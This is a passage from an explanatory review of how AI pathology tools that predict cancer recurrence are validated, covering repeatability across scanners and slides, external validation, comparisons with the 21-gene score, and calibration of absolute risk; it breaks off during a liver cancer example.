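The sample with the highest CV, 8.4%, had a mean score of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Its mean was 22 standard deviations below the cut-off, and it never changed category. Sample 25 had half that CV, 4.2%, but its mean was only 0.4 points above the cut-off and its standard deviation was 1.27, so *z* was about 0.3. A company could therefore report an excellent average CV even though some patients' risk categories were little better than random.

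The same caution applies to the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from repeating the test. An ICC of 1 would mean no measurement error. Dantone and colleagues, most of whom work for Ataraxis, tested Ataraxis Breast RISK on 30 cases. The ICC was 0.99 both when one operator processed the cases on three days and when two operators processed them, and no patient changed risk category. With only 30 cases, the true rate of agreement on risk category could be as low as 88% or 89%.

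They then compared two laboratories with different scanners on a larger set of 160 cases. The ICC was still 0.97, but agreement on risk category fell to 94.7%, so about one patient in 19 was high risk in one laboratory and low risk in the other. All the disagreements were near the 10% threshold. They barely lowered the ICC because patients' scores differ so widely that a small shift near the threshold adds almost nothing to the total variation.

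Simulated errors in the clinical data reduced agreement more than a change of laboratory did. Dantone and colleagues gave each patient a 10% chance of a tumour or nodal stage one step too high or low, a 10% chance of the wrong tumour type, and a 10% chance that a positive receptor result became negative. They also shifted ages by about a year. Agreement with the original category fell to 90.0% and the ICC to 0.85. They think this overstates the problem, since real receptor errors mostly occur in borderline tumours. Even so, having someone check the entered tumour size and nodal status seems an easy way to prevent some wrong results.

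### Other scanners and newly cut sections

Academic studies suggest that scanner effects are common in this kind of software. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on each of five machines. They tested 14 pretrained networks that turn image tiles into lists of numbers. They trained small models on each network's output to predict tumour grade and receptor status, using a separate set of American patients.

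The models ranked patients about equally well on most scanners, as measured by the AUC, which works like the C-index for a yes-or-no outcome. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between scanners, so a fixed cut-off would label more patients positive on some machines than on others. Reporting only the AUC would hide this shift. Agreement between scanners on the final category ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger and newer networks were not reliably better. Two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the make of scanner mattered more than the individual machine.

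None of these models predicted recurrence, and Thiringer and colleagues did not test Ataraxis's network or Artera's software. But the pattern resembles the gap between Artera's two scanners, one of which usually gave higher scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 networks across 34 medical centres that also found the networks remained sensitive to technical differences.

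Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, repeated the cutting and staining as well as the scanning. They trained models to separate patients who died of colorectal cancer within three years from those who stayed well for more than five. They tested the models on two sections from each of nearly 2,900 trial patients. A British laboratory stained and scanned one section, and a Norwegian laboratory stained the other and scanned it on five machines. The models put two images from the same patient in the same category in 75% to 91% of comparisons on average, depending on the pretrained network.

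That is much worse than the companies' results. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these were research models for another cancer and the average mixes new sections with rescans of the same section. But it suggests that rescanning existing slides understates the variation patients would face in practice.

Henriksen and colleagues also found a fairly good remedy, which was to add a penalty during training whenever a model gave different scores to two scans of the same slide. Agreement then rose above 93% for six of the eight networks, and the ranking of patients improved for seven, so a developer who skips this step can't easily argue that robustness would have reduced accuracy.

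### Choosing a different slide

A breast tumour often fills several slides, and one may show mostly invasive cancer while another shows mostly scar or immune cells. Koyun, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of slides affects a model's predictions in *Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI*. They trained six types of model on one public collection of breast cancers, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested them on 400 slides from 122 patients in another, CPTAC. During testing they varied only which slides the model received.

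The recurrence endpoint was a research surrogate for the 21-gene Recurrence Score. Neither collection includes real Oncotype DX results, so the researchers applied the published formula to RNA measurements and chose a cut-off that classed about 15% of the training patients as high risk. The models learned to predict this category, not whether the cancer came back. The training patients all had HR+/HER2− disease, but 25 of the 122 test patients were HER2-positive, a group for whom the 21-gene assay is not intended.

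| Slides used for each patient | AUC for the surrogate, range over six models |
|---|---|
| The slide with the most accurate prediction | 0.948–0.972 |
| One slide picked at random | 0.773–0.862 |
| The slide with the least accurate prediction | 0.460–0.636 |
| All available slides together | 0.814–0.888 |

The gap between the top and third rows is large, but Koyun and colleagues stress that these rows are outer limits. To find the best and worst slides, the researchers had to know the right answer for each patient, which no laboratory could do. Nor would any laboratory pick the worst slide every time by chance. Any score with some random error would also look bad if someone kept only its worst result for each patient.

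The realistic comparison is between one random slide and all the slides. Using all of them raised the AUC by 0.026 to 0.041, depending on the model, without retraining, and reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities for all six models. The gain for the group is modest, but the changes for individual patients could be large. A clinician would want to know how often two ordinary slides from one patient give different categories, which the AUC doesn't measure.

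Slides with little tumour explain only a small part of the variation. When Koyun and colleagues removed slides on which 5% or less of the tissue looked like tumour, the gap between the best and worst results for one model shrank from 0.346 to 0.308. Some of the rest may come from real differences within tumours and some from slide preparation, particularly as the test collection included frozen tissue, which looks different from the paraffin sections hospitals normally use. The random-slide result comes from a single draw, so another draw might have given a somewhat different figure.

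Artera instructs laboratories to upload every slide that shares the tumour's highest grade, and the patient's report gives the highest risk category found. This avoids missing an aggressive area, but it makes a "high" result more likely for patients with more slides. If each slide from a borderline tumour had a 20% chance of being rated high, and the slides varied independently, three slides would give a 49% chance of at least one high rating. Artera's validation study required only one slide per patient, so its observed rates may not quite apply to patients with several. Dantone and colleagues used one slide per patient and acknowledge that they could not test the effect of using more.

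### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Software that ignored the slide and gave every patient a score of 12 would have a CV of zero and pass any precision study, but it would be useless. More realistically, a model could respond consistently to a tissue feature that has little to do with recurrence, or could consistently report twice each patient's actual risk.

The Ataraxis data show that close agreement between laboratories is little evidence of accuracy. In the 160 patients whose scores matched closely between laboratories, the C-index was 0.63 in both. Only 19 of them had a recurrence, so the 95% confidence interval in Ataraxis's own laboratory ran from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.77. Dantone and colleagues say the study was too small to judge prognostic performance. Repeatability testing can rule a score out, but a score that passes still needs to be tested against patients' outcomes.

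### Requirements before use

A report should state how much the score would be likely to change if the laboratory repeated the test, and should mark a grey zone around the cut-off. The ArteraAI Breast report has no such margin, but one can be estimated from the precision study. On the Philips scanner, the standard deviation was about half a point for samples just below 30 and about 1.4 points for those just above, so two standard deviations either side gives a zone from roughly 29 to 33. If scores in the validation study were spread evenly within each reported range, about one patient in ten would fall inside it. This is a minimum estimate, because it leaves out variation from different scanners, new sections and the choice of slide. Clinicians have to use their judgement about what to do for a patient in the zone, so they need to know when a score falls there.

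Image checks matter because the software may return a score that looks reliable even when the image is poor. Artera's instructions tell laboratory staff to check that the image is sharp, free of defects and includes all the tissue, and a pathologist must confirm that it contains cancer. Dantone and colleagues tested their checks with one blank slide and one without the right tumour, and the laboratory stopped both before the software produced a score. These were easy cases, so a slightly blurred slide or one with very little tumour would be a better test. Laboratories should also set a minimum tumour content in advance. *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic and Prognostic Support in Breast Cancer* notes that software can also flag poor slides automatically.

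A laboratory should use only scanners on which the company has validated the score, at the validated settings. For ArteraAI Breast, these are the Philips and Leica models from the precision study, at 40× magnification, although the FDA has agreed to a procedure for adding others. Samples 25 to 27 show that validated scanners aren't necessarily interchangeable, so the report should name the scanner, and companies should publish how often the category changes when the same slide is scanned on a different approved machine.

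## Retrospective validation in new patients

Checking a ten-year prediction on patients diagnosed today would take ten years, so researchers usually test recurrence-risk scores on patients diagnosed years ago. They run the software on stored slides or scans, then compare the scores with what happened to those patients. A retrospective study like this can take months and include thousands of people.

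Retrospective validation in new patients can show whether a score ranks patients in the right order, at least among patients like those in the study. It can't establish what percentage of high-risk patients will relapse at another hospital, because that also depends on how the hospital treats them. It also can't show that using the score helps anyone.

### How new the patients are

A model nearly always appears more accurate on the patients it was trained on, because it has partly memorised their data. Testing it on other patients removes that advantage, but how much those patients differ from the training group varies.

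The easiest way to test a model on new patients is to set some patients aside at random before training. They share their hospitals, scanners and doctors with the training patients, so the model can still rely on features specific to that setting, such as the shade of pink in one laboratory's stained slides. Testing on patients who came to the same hospitals in later years also checks whether the model still works after care changes. Patients from other hospitals are a much harder test because the staining, the scanners and the mix of patients may all differ, and patients from other countries usually differ even more. The strongest test is for investigators who did not help build the model to run the locked version on their own patients and publish the results, whatever they are.

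In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) trained models on slides from 508 men whose prostates had been removed for cancer at a hospital in Nijmegen. The models predicted biochemical recurrence, a rise in the blood marker PSA that usually comes before any visible return of the cancer. One model, which used a small network pretrained only on prostate slides, had a C-index of 0.71 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some patients and tests on the rest. Its C-index fell to 0.65 on 100 other men from Nijmegen, 0.63 in Cologne, 0.57 in an American cohort and 0.50, no better than chance, at a hospital in Brazil.

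Cross-validation alone would have made this look like a decent test. Grisi and colleagues largely fixed its weaker performance in the three outside cohorts by adding 298 men from many, mostly American, hospitals to the training data, which raised the C-index there to between 0.66 and 0.69. They describe their test data as "four independent international cohorts", although the 100 Nijmegen men came from a hospital that also supplied training data. Many papers use "external validation" just as loosely, so it's worth checking where the patients came from.

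### Stored samples from finished trials

In 2009 Richard Simon, Soonmyung Paik and Daniel Hayes argued in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* that stored samples from a finished trial can provide evidence close in strength to that from a new trial. In this "prospective-retrospective" approach, researchers study past patients but fix their plan before they look at the results. Trial patients are useful for this because staff followed them on a schedule and carefully recorded their treatment and outcomes.

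Simon, Paik and Hayes set several conditions for studies that use stored trial samples. Enough samples must survive, and the patients they came from must represent the whole trial. The test must work reliably on stored tissue. The researchers must write down the full analysis in advance, for one locked test with its cut-off already chosen. A second, similar study must then confirm the result. Without a written plan, a team could try several cut-offs, endpoints and subgroups and publish the best combination, and that result would probably look worse in the next set of patients.

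Among the breast cancer tools, MI Clarity comes closest to this design. Mamounas and colleagues built the model and chose its cut-off using one completed trial, NSABP B-42, then applied the locked version to stored slides from TAILORx. They had usable slides and clinical data for 6,516 of the roughly 10,000 women in TAILORx. Nobody has yet repeated the test in a third trial.

Another model, ICM+, combines slide images, clinical data and a wider panel of genes than the 21-gene score uses. Joseph Sparano, who presented it, told AACR that the goal was to estimate recurrence risk out to 15 years. ECOG-ACRIN's *From the Co-Chairs December 2025* (2025) describes the model as "prospectively validated". However, the researchers both trained and tested it on TAILORx samples, from women who joined the trial between 2006 and 2010. Because the test samples were a held-out part of the same trial, this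 was a weaker test than MI Clarity's.

### What the C-index and hazard ratio hide

The C-index depends on how much patients' risks vary. In the invented example from earlier, four equal groups had ten-year risks of 3%, 6%, 12% and 24%, and a score that gave everyone the correct risk had a C-index of about 0.72. Suppose a hospital orders the score only for patients in the two lowest groups. The predictions are still correct, but the C-index drops to about 0.59 because these patients' risks differ less. C-indexes from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a low one in a group of similar patients may not mean the score is bad.

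The C-index also gives equal weight to every pair of patients. Correctly ranking two women at 1% and 2% risk, who probably would not want chemotherapy, raises it as much as correctly ranking two women on opposite sides of a decision threshold.

The hazard ratio usually compares the rate of recurrence in the high-risk group with the rate in the low-risk group. It depends on the cut-off. In the same invented example, counting only the top group as high risk makes the high-risk patients 3.4 times as likely to relapse as the rest. Counting the top two groups gives a ratio of 4.0, and counting the top three gives 4.7, all from one unchanged score. (These are ratios of risks, but hazard ratios behave similarly.)

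A hazard ratio also doesn't measure absolute risk. A ratio of 3 could mean risks of 3% and 1%, which might not change anyone's treatment, or 30% and 11%, which could. Some hazard ratios are also calculated per step on a score instead of between two groups. Witowski and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 3.63 for each 0.2 increase in the Ataraxis score, which runs from 0 to 1, so it isn't comparable with a high-versus-low figure from another tool.

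### The main studies

| Score | Patients tested | Events | Compared with | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArteraAI Breast | 1,271 at three US sites | 45 distant metastases by 5 years, 72 by 10 | Average risk in the study | Ten-year risk 2.8% if low, 16.6% if high | Artera |
| ArteraAI Prostate | 886 at three US sites | At most 72 distant metastases by 10 years | Average risk in the study | Ten-year risk 3.3% if low, 28.1% if high | Artera |
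| Ataraxis Breast RISK (early version) | 3,502 in five cohorts | 279 recurrences | 21-gene score, in 858 patients | C-index 0.71 overall; 0.67 against 0.61 | Ataraxis with hospital researchers |
| MI Clarity | 4,300 from TAILORx, free of recurrence at 5 years | 235 late distant recurrences | Grade, 21-gene score and other factors, by adjustment | Hazard ratio 1.89; 1.61 adjusted | Caris with trial researchers |
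| PreciseBreast | 739 at one Dutch hospital | 130 recurrences or deaths | Clinical facts alone; MammaPrint, in 252 patients | C-index 0.71 against 0.69; 0.51 against 0.52 | PreciseDx with the hospital's pathology laboratory |
| TumorSight Risk | 2,138 at several centres | 183 recurrences | Clinical factors, by adjustment | Hazard ratio 2.81; 2.18 adjusted | Group led by Matthew Goetz, Mayo Clinic |
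| Nijmegen prostate model | 1,574 in four countries | Biochemical recurrences | CAPRA-S, a clinical score | C-index 0.69–0.76 against 0.73–0.77 | The model's developers with other hospitals |

The ArteraAI Prostate event count is an upper limit calculated from the average ten-year risk of 8.1%, which the FDA gives in its summary.

According to the FDA's summary, 0.9% of patients in ArteraAI Breast's Low group and 8.7% in its High group had distant metastasis within five years. The ten-year risk was 2.1% for patients scoring below 25 and 27.7% for those scoring 50 or more. The summary doesn't include a C-index or hazard ratio, but the ten-year risks in its four score bands imply a C-index of roughly 0.76, which is high for this field.

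The study included women with and without affected lymph nodes, and tumours from 1 mm to 125 mm across. Tumour size and nodal status are both inputs to the score, and they alone would have ranked such varied patients fairly well. The summary includes no comparison with a score based only on those two inputs, so it is unclear how much the slide image contributed to the ranking.

In practice, this is also close to a single-hospital study, because one of the three sites supplied 1,031 of the 1,271 patients. Another supplied 54. At the study's average risk, about two of those 54 would have had a metastasis within five years, far too few to show whether the score works there.

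MI Clarity did much worse in new patients. Mamounas and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 5.71 between the high- and low-risk groups in cross-validation within B-42. In TAILORx it was 1.89. Overfitting to B-42 probably explains some of the fall. But all TAILORx patients were node-negative, so nodal status, one of the model's three clinical inputs, couldn't help to rank them. About 86% of the TAILORx women also took some endocrine therapy beyond five years, which may have prevented recurrences that the model would have predicted.

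A hazard ratio of 1.89 is statistically convincing but clinically modest. The model classed 740 women as high risk and 3,560 as low risk. If the two groups had similar follow-up, about 170 of the 235 late recurrences occurred in the low-risk group, because it was nearly five times as large, even though each woman's risk was lower. For a woman who wants to stop endocrine therapy after five years, "low risk" doesn't mean that no late recurrences are expected in her group.

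For TumorSight Risk, OncLive reports that 88.9% of low-risk patients and 69.6% of high-risk patients were free of recurrence at ten years. The researchers worked without knowing the outcomes and chose their main analysis in advance, which is good practice. Only 167 high-risk patients were still in the analysis after five years, so the 69.6% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 59.1% to 77.9%). The study also divided patients into two risk categories, while the cleared product reports three, so these figures are hard to apply to a patient with an "intermediate" result.

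### Too few recurrences

The precision of a validation study depends mainly on how many patients relapse. A study of 10,000 patients with only 20 recurrences provides little information about who relapses. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events, and preferably 200. The ArteraAI Breast study has 72 even at ten years, and the ArteraAI Prostate study has no more. The PreciseBreast and TumorSight Risk studies reach 100, and the Ataraxis and MI Clarity studies reach 200.

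Richard Riley and colleagues, in their guidance on sample size, recommend calculating the number from the precision one wants instead of relying on a fixed rule. One of their formulas concerns the ratio of observed to expected events, O/E:

standard error of log(O/E) ≈ √((1 − *p*) / *d*),

where *p* is the average risk and *d* the number of events. For ArteraAI Breast at five years, *p* is 3.6% and *d* is 45, so the standard error is about 0.15. Even if a score's percentages were exactly right, a study of this size could easily find a third more metastases than predicted, or a quarter fewer, by chance. Narrowing this to about 10% either way would take around 370 metastases, and none of the breast cancer studies in the table has that many events. Patients who leave follow-up early make the uncertainty somewhat larger still.

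Dividing patients into risk categories leaves fewer metastases in each. The 0.9% five-year risk in ArteraAI's Low group is based on seven metastases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 1.8%. Even the upper end is low, so this uncertainty may not matter much to a woman deciding about chemotherapy. It matters more in the High group, where the interval for ten-year risk runs from 12.8% to 21.5%. If chemotherapy prevents 30% of distant metastases, it would lower that risk by about 4 to 6 percentage points, and some women would accept chemotherapy for a 6-point reduction but not for a 4-point one.

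Comparing two scores requires an especially large number of events, because the difference between them is often small. The Ataraxis comparison with the 21-gene score included 67 recurrences across three hospitals. The PreciseBreast comparison with MammaPrint, a 70-gene assay, included 16 events, which is too few to establish which test is better.

### Missing patients and older treatments

Researchers can only test a score on patients whose slides are still available. Small tumours may leave too little tissue to keep, and a laboratory may use up a sample on other tests. Mamounas and colleagues had slides and outcomes for 57% of the women in the B-42 trial. They compared these women with the rest of the trial and found only minor differences, in nodal status and HER2 status. That is reassuring, but the tumours could still differ in ways the trial didn't record.

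Other patients are missing because the researchers excluded them. Westenend and colleagues left out purely lobular tumours, the second most common type of invasive breast cancer, along with several rarer types. Artera's breast study left out patients who had had another cancer in the previous five years, other than minor skin cancers, and those who had been treated for the tumour before surgery. These exclusions are reasonable, but a clinician should check that a patient would have qualified for the study before relying on its results. For example, the Dutch PreciseBreast figures may not apply to a woman with purely lobular cancer.

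Follow-up can also end too early. Median follow-up in the five Ataraxis cohorts was 4.5 years, yet about half of recurrences in HR+/HER2− disease occur after five years. In Artera's study, which included women diagnosed as late as 2019, 57 of 444 high-risk patients (13%) had a metastasis within ten years. The estimated risk is higher, at 16.6%, because the standard method (Kaplan–Meier) accounts for patients whose follow-up ended early. It assumes those patients had the same later risk as the ones who stayed. If women who moved away were healthier than those who kept coming back, the estimate would be too high.

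The drawback of long follow-up is that the treatment is out of date. B-42 and TAILORx both took place before doctors gave CDK4/6 inhibitors to women with early breast cancer, as Mamounas and colleagues acknowledge. The FDA first approved one for this use in 2021, two years after the last diagnosis in Artera's study. The American men in the Nijmegen study had their operations between 1993 and 2001.

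Newer drugs probably reduce the accuracy of the predicted percentages more than the accuracy of the ranking. A tumour that looked aggressive in 2008 would still look aggressive today, but a patient who now takes a CDK4/6 inhibitor should have a lower risk of recurrence than a similar patient had then. Doctors mostly give these drugs to higher-risk patients, so the difference in recurrence between high-risk and low-risk groups may also shrink. Old data can therefore support the claim that one woman is at higher risk than another, but they are weaker evidence for the exact percentage a score gives her.

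### What the score adds to grade, stage and genomic tests

In some studies, the AI score added little to the clinical facts that doctors already had.

Westenend and colleagues tested the full PreciseBreast score, which combines an image with clinical facts, against a version that used only the clinical facts. The C-index was 0.71 for the full score and 0.69 for the clinical version, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.49). A version using only the image had a C-index of 0.66. The full score also beat a simpler clinical model based on the one in the MINDACT trial, which had a C-index of 0.60. But PreciseBreast's clinical version beat that model too, so the result mainly shows that PreciseDx found a better way to combine clinical facts.

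Outside the training hospital, the prostate image model had a lower C-index in all three cohorts than CAPRA-S, a score based on PSA and the pathologist's findings after surgery. Combining the two slightly raised the C-index, from 0.761 to 0.779 in the American men, from 0.772 to 0.788 in Brazil and from 0.747 to 0.749 in Cologne. These gains may be overestimates, because Grisi and colleagues worked out the best combination separately in each test cohort, whereas a hospital using the model would need a combination fixed in advance.

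Other tools did better. MI Clarity's hazard ratio was still 1.61 after adjustment for age, tumour size, grade, chemotherapy, the 21-gene score and other factors. TumorSight Risk's was 2.18 after adjustment for clinical factors. For Ataraxis, Witowski and colleagues adjusted for the 21-gene score, grade and race, and found a hazard ratio of 3.11 for each 0.2 step in the score. They did not include tumour size and nodal status in that adjustment. Both are inputs to the Ataraxis score, so some of the extra information could have come from them. However, the slide part of the score remained informative after a separate adjustment for the clinical part, so the image does seem to add information.

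An adjusted hazard ratio above 1 shows that a score contains some new information, but not how many patients would get a different and better estimate. To find that out, researchers would need to compare predictions for the same patients with and without the AI score, as Westenend and colleagues did for clinical facts.

### Head to head with the 21-gene score

For patients with HR+/HER2− cancer, the most useful comparison is with the 21-gene Recurrence Score, since many of their doctors already order it.

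| AI score | Patients | C-index, AI | C-index, 21-gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxis, three hospitals combined | 858 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Ataraxis, Karmanos (Detroit) | 168 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Ataraxis, Basel | 269 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Ataraxis, Chicago | 421 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| AI-Path | TAILORx | 0.678 | 0.640 |
| ICM+, conference figures | 1,621 from TAILORx | 0.733 | 0.631 |
| ICM+, after journal publication | 1,621 from TAILORx | 0.735 | 0.578 |

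The Ataraxis result is suggestive but not conclusive. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 0.61–0.74 for the AI test and 0.49–0.73 for the 21-gene score, and the two tests' ranking reversed in Chicago, the largest of the three cohorts. Witowski and colleagues called their test "more accurate" than the 21-gene score in their 2025 preprint. In the version published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, they claimed only "numerically higher discrimination", which fits the data better.

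The preprint also reports that the AI test would put 78% of these patients in a different risk category. Most of these changes are an artefact, because the AI test has no intermediate category and so all 526 patients with intermediate 21-gene scores had to move. The other 140 moved between low and high, and the choice of test could well have changed their treatment.

The TAILORx comparisons are larger. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven multimodal strategy improves risk stratification in early breast cancer* reports an advantage of 0.038 for AI-Path, an AI pathology score, which was unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). The size of ICM+'s advantage is unclear. Particle.news' *AI Multimodal Model Outperforms Oncotype DX for Long-Term Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* gives a C-index of 0.631 for the 21-gene score in the 1,621 test patients. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI tool helps predict risk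 of breast cancer recurrence*, written after the study came out in *npj Breast Cancer*, gives 0.578 in what appears to be the same group. The C-index for ICM+ is nearly the same in both accounts, so its advantage is about 0.10 in the first and 0.16 in the second, and neither explains the difference. ICM+ also needs gene measurements, so it wouldn't spare patients the cost of a molecular test.

All these comparisons are biased against the 21-gene score, because doctors had acted on it. In TAILORx, women with scores of 26 or more were meant to have chemotherapy. If the chemotherapy worked, it prevented some of the recurrences the score had predicted, which made the score look less accurate. Nobody chose treatment by the AI scores, so this bias affected them less. Westenend and colleagues mention the same problem with MammaPrint, where 81% of the patients classed as high risk had chemotherapy,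 against 3% of those classed as low risk.

The AI scores' most convincing advantage is in predicting late recurrence. Among TAILORx patients, AI-Path had a C-index of 0.650 for distant recurrence after five years, against 0.568 for the 21-gene score. The conference figures for ICM+ were 0.705 against 0.527. ECOG-ACRIN reports that images were best at predicting late recurrence and molecular data at predicting early recurrence, which suggests that the two kinds of test may work better together than alone. But all of this evidence comes from one trial. O'Sullivan quotes Richard Reitherman, a radiologist not involved in the ICM+ study, as wanting the results reproduced in large, independent and diverse groups of patients.

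### Who ran the studies

The score's developers ran or co-wrote at least six of the seven studies in the main table. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong. Westenend and colleagues kept the staff who reviewed the images from knowing the patients' outcomes, and they published results unfavourable to PreciseBreast. But developers decide which patients to include and which comparisons to emphasise, and they may not publish a study that goes badly.

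The PreciseBreast paper reports that PreciseBreast significantly outperformed MammaPrint, but the comparison was generous. The paper apparently compared PreciseBreast's C-index of 0.71 in all 739 patients with MammaPrint's 0.52 in the 252 who had had that test. In those 252 patients, PreciseBreast had a C-index of 0.51, and a smaller proportion of its high-risk patients than of its low-risk patients had events. With so few events, these results are weak evidence, but they don't support the paper's description of PreciseBreast as an alternative to genomic assays.

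A better study would run several locked scores on the same stored slides and have an independent group analyze the results. Every score would then be tested on the same patients, with the same endpoint and follow-up, and the analysts could include a simple clinical model and the 21-gene score for comparison. The TAILORx slides would suit this well for any score not trained on them. Three AI scores already have results from that trial, but those results come from different subsets of patients, so clinicians can't use them to choose between the scores.

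## Calibration studies of absolute risk

Most validation studies report how well a score ranks patients by risk. Calibration studies test whether the predicted risks match observed recurrence rates, which a patient needs to know when deciding about chemotherapy.

Suppose a score predicts an average ten-year recurrence risk of 12% for 1,000 patients, or 120 recurrences, but only 80 patients (8%) relapse. The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is 80/120, or 0.67. Multiplying every prediction by two-thirds would bring the ratio to 1 without changing the C-index. With 80 recurrences, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.54 to 0.82, so chance is unlikely to explain the error.

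Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million British patients. The second model had a slightly higher AUC than the first (0.776 against 0.771), so anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked it, but it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, the first model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second 206.

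*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, notes that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, even when they claim external validation.

### How researchers measure calibration

O/E, one of the three numbers that the ESMO panel asks researchers to report, compares two averages:

O/E = observed proportion who recur by time *t* / mean predicted risk at time *t*.

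A ratio below 1 means the predictions are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so researchers also fit a line relating observed to predicted risk on the log-odds scale:

logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This line gives the other two numbers. The **calibration slope** is *b*. When it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. The **calibration intercept** is the value of *a* when the slope is fixed at 1, and it is negative when the predictions are too high. Some papers instead report the *a* estimated together with *b*, which is harder to interpret. For outcomes that unfold over years, log(−log(1 − *p*)) often replaces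 the logit.

In these invented examples, half the patients are at lower risk and half at higher risk.

| Score | Predicted risk, lower and higher half | Observed risk, lower and higher half | O/E | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too extreme | 4% and 28% | 8% and 24% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Too compressed | 8% and 24% | 4% and 28% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Too high | 12% and 33% | 8% and 24% | 0.71 | −0.45 | 1.00 |

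The first two scores are right on average, yet the first gives lower-risk patients half their true risk and the second gives them double.

A calibration slope below 1 is a common sign of overfitting, because a model that has learned random noise makes predictions that are too extreme. In an example from *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models*, researchers fitted a model to two-thirds of a breast cancer dataset and tested it on the rest. The slope was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.00), even though all the patients came from the same source.

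A model can have a calibration slope near 1 and still underestimate risk. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, trained an illustrative model of five-year breast cancer recurrence on 1,546 patients from Rotterdam and tested it on 686 German patients. The slope was 1.10, but the German patients had 27% more recurrences than the model predicted (O/E 1.27).

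A **smoothed calibration curve** shows where the errors lie. Researchers plot observed against predicted risk and use a flexible method, such as splines, to draw a curve *c*(*p*), the estimated observed risk among patients with predicted risk *p*. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal, where *c*(*p*) = *p*, and a curve below the diagonal means the predictions are too high. The integrated calibration index (ICI) summarises the gap:

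ICI = average of |*p* − *c*(*p*)| over all patients.

Riley and colleagues' model had an integrated calibration index (ICI) of 0.109, meaning that its predicted risks differed from observed risks by about 11 percentage points on average. E50 and E90 are the median and 90th percentile of that difference.

Many papers plot only a few group averages instead of a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues warn that researchers can hide errors in these plots by changing the number of groups. For a precise curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. Most of the breast cancer studies don't reach that minimum.

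To check calibration, outside researchers also need the developer to supply either the model's baseline risk or the percentage risk the software gives each patient. Royston and Altman (2013) explain in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* that a Cox model gives each patient's risk relative to an unspecified baseline. Researchers who have only the scores can therefore test how well the model ranks patients, but not whether its percentages are accurate.

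### Patients who leave follow-up or die of other causes

Suppose researchers follow 100 patients. Four relapse in the first five years, 46 leave follow-up at the five-year mark, and four of the remaining 50 relapse in the next five years. A simple count gives a ten-year risk of 8%, but nobody knows whether the 46 who left, called "censored" patients, relapsed later. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of staying relapse-free in each period, 96% and 92%, to get 88.3%, which means a ten-year risk of 11.7%. A score that predicted 12% would therefore look badly miscalibrated if it were compared with the simple count, even though it nearly matches the better estimate.

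For a smoothed curve, researchers need a value for each patient, including those who left early. One solution is the pseudo-value,

pseudo-value for patient *i* = *n* × *F* − (*n* − 1) × *F*₋ᵢ,

where *F* is the estimated risk in all *n* patients and *F*₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient *i*. It measures that patient's contribution to the overall estimate, and researchers can then smooth the values against the predictions.

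The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that patients who leave a study could still relapse later, which is false of patients who have died of other causes. Suppose that, of 1,000 elderly patients, 50 relapse in the first five years, 300 die of something else by the end of that period, and another 50 relapse in the next five years. The true proportion who relapse is 10%, but treating the deaths as ordinary departures gives 12.3%. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* recommends the cumulative incidence function instead, which takes patients out of the at-risk group when they die without assuming that they could relapse later.

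Models that ignore the competing risk of death can greatly overestimate absolute risk. In *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure*, a standard Cox model predicted a four-year risk of kidney failure of 40% for patients whose observed risk was below 30%. For recurrence scores, the problem is probably worst in older men with prostate cancer, many of whom die of other causes within ten years.

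*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* adapts the calibration curve, the ICI, E50 and E90 for patients who may die of something else first. However, *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing measures don't suit this setting and proposes two new ones.

### A liver cancer model that ranked patients well

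Miao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence*, built a Cox model that predicts recurrence within two years of liver cancer surgery, using a blood marker and five features that radiologists read from an MRI scan. They fitted it to 258 patients at one Chinese hospital and tested it unchanged on 62 at another, 30 of whom relapsed. The C-index in the new patients was 0.892, higher than in the original ones and far above that of any of the breast cancer tools.

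| Risk group | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16 | 22.0% | 0% |
| Second | 15 | 37.5% | 13.3% |
| Third | 15 | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Highest | 16 | 94.5% | 100% |

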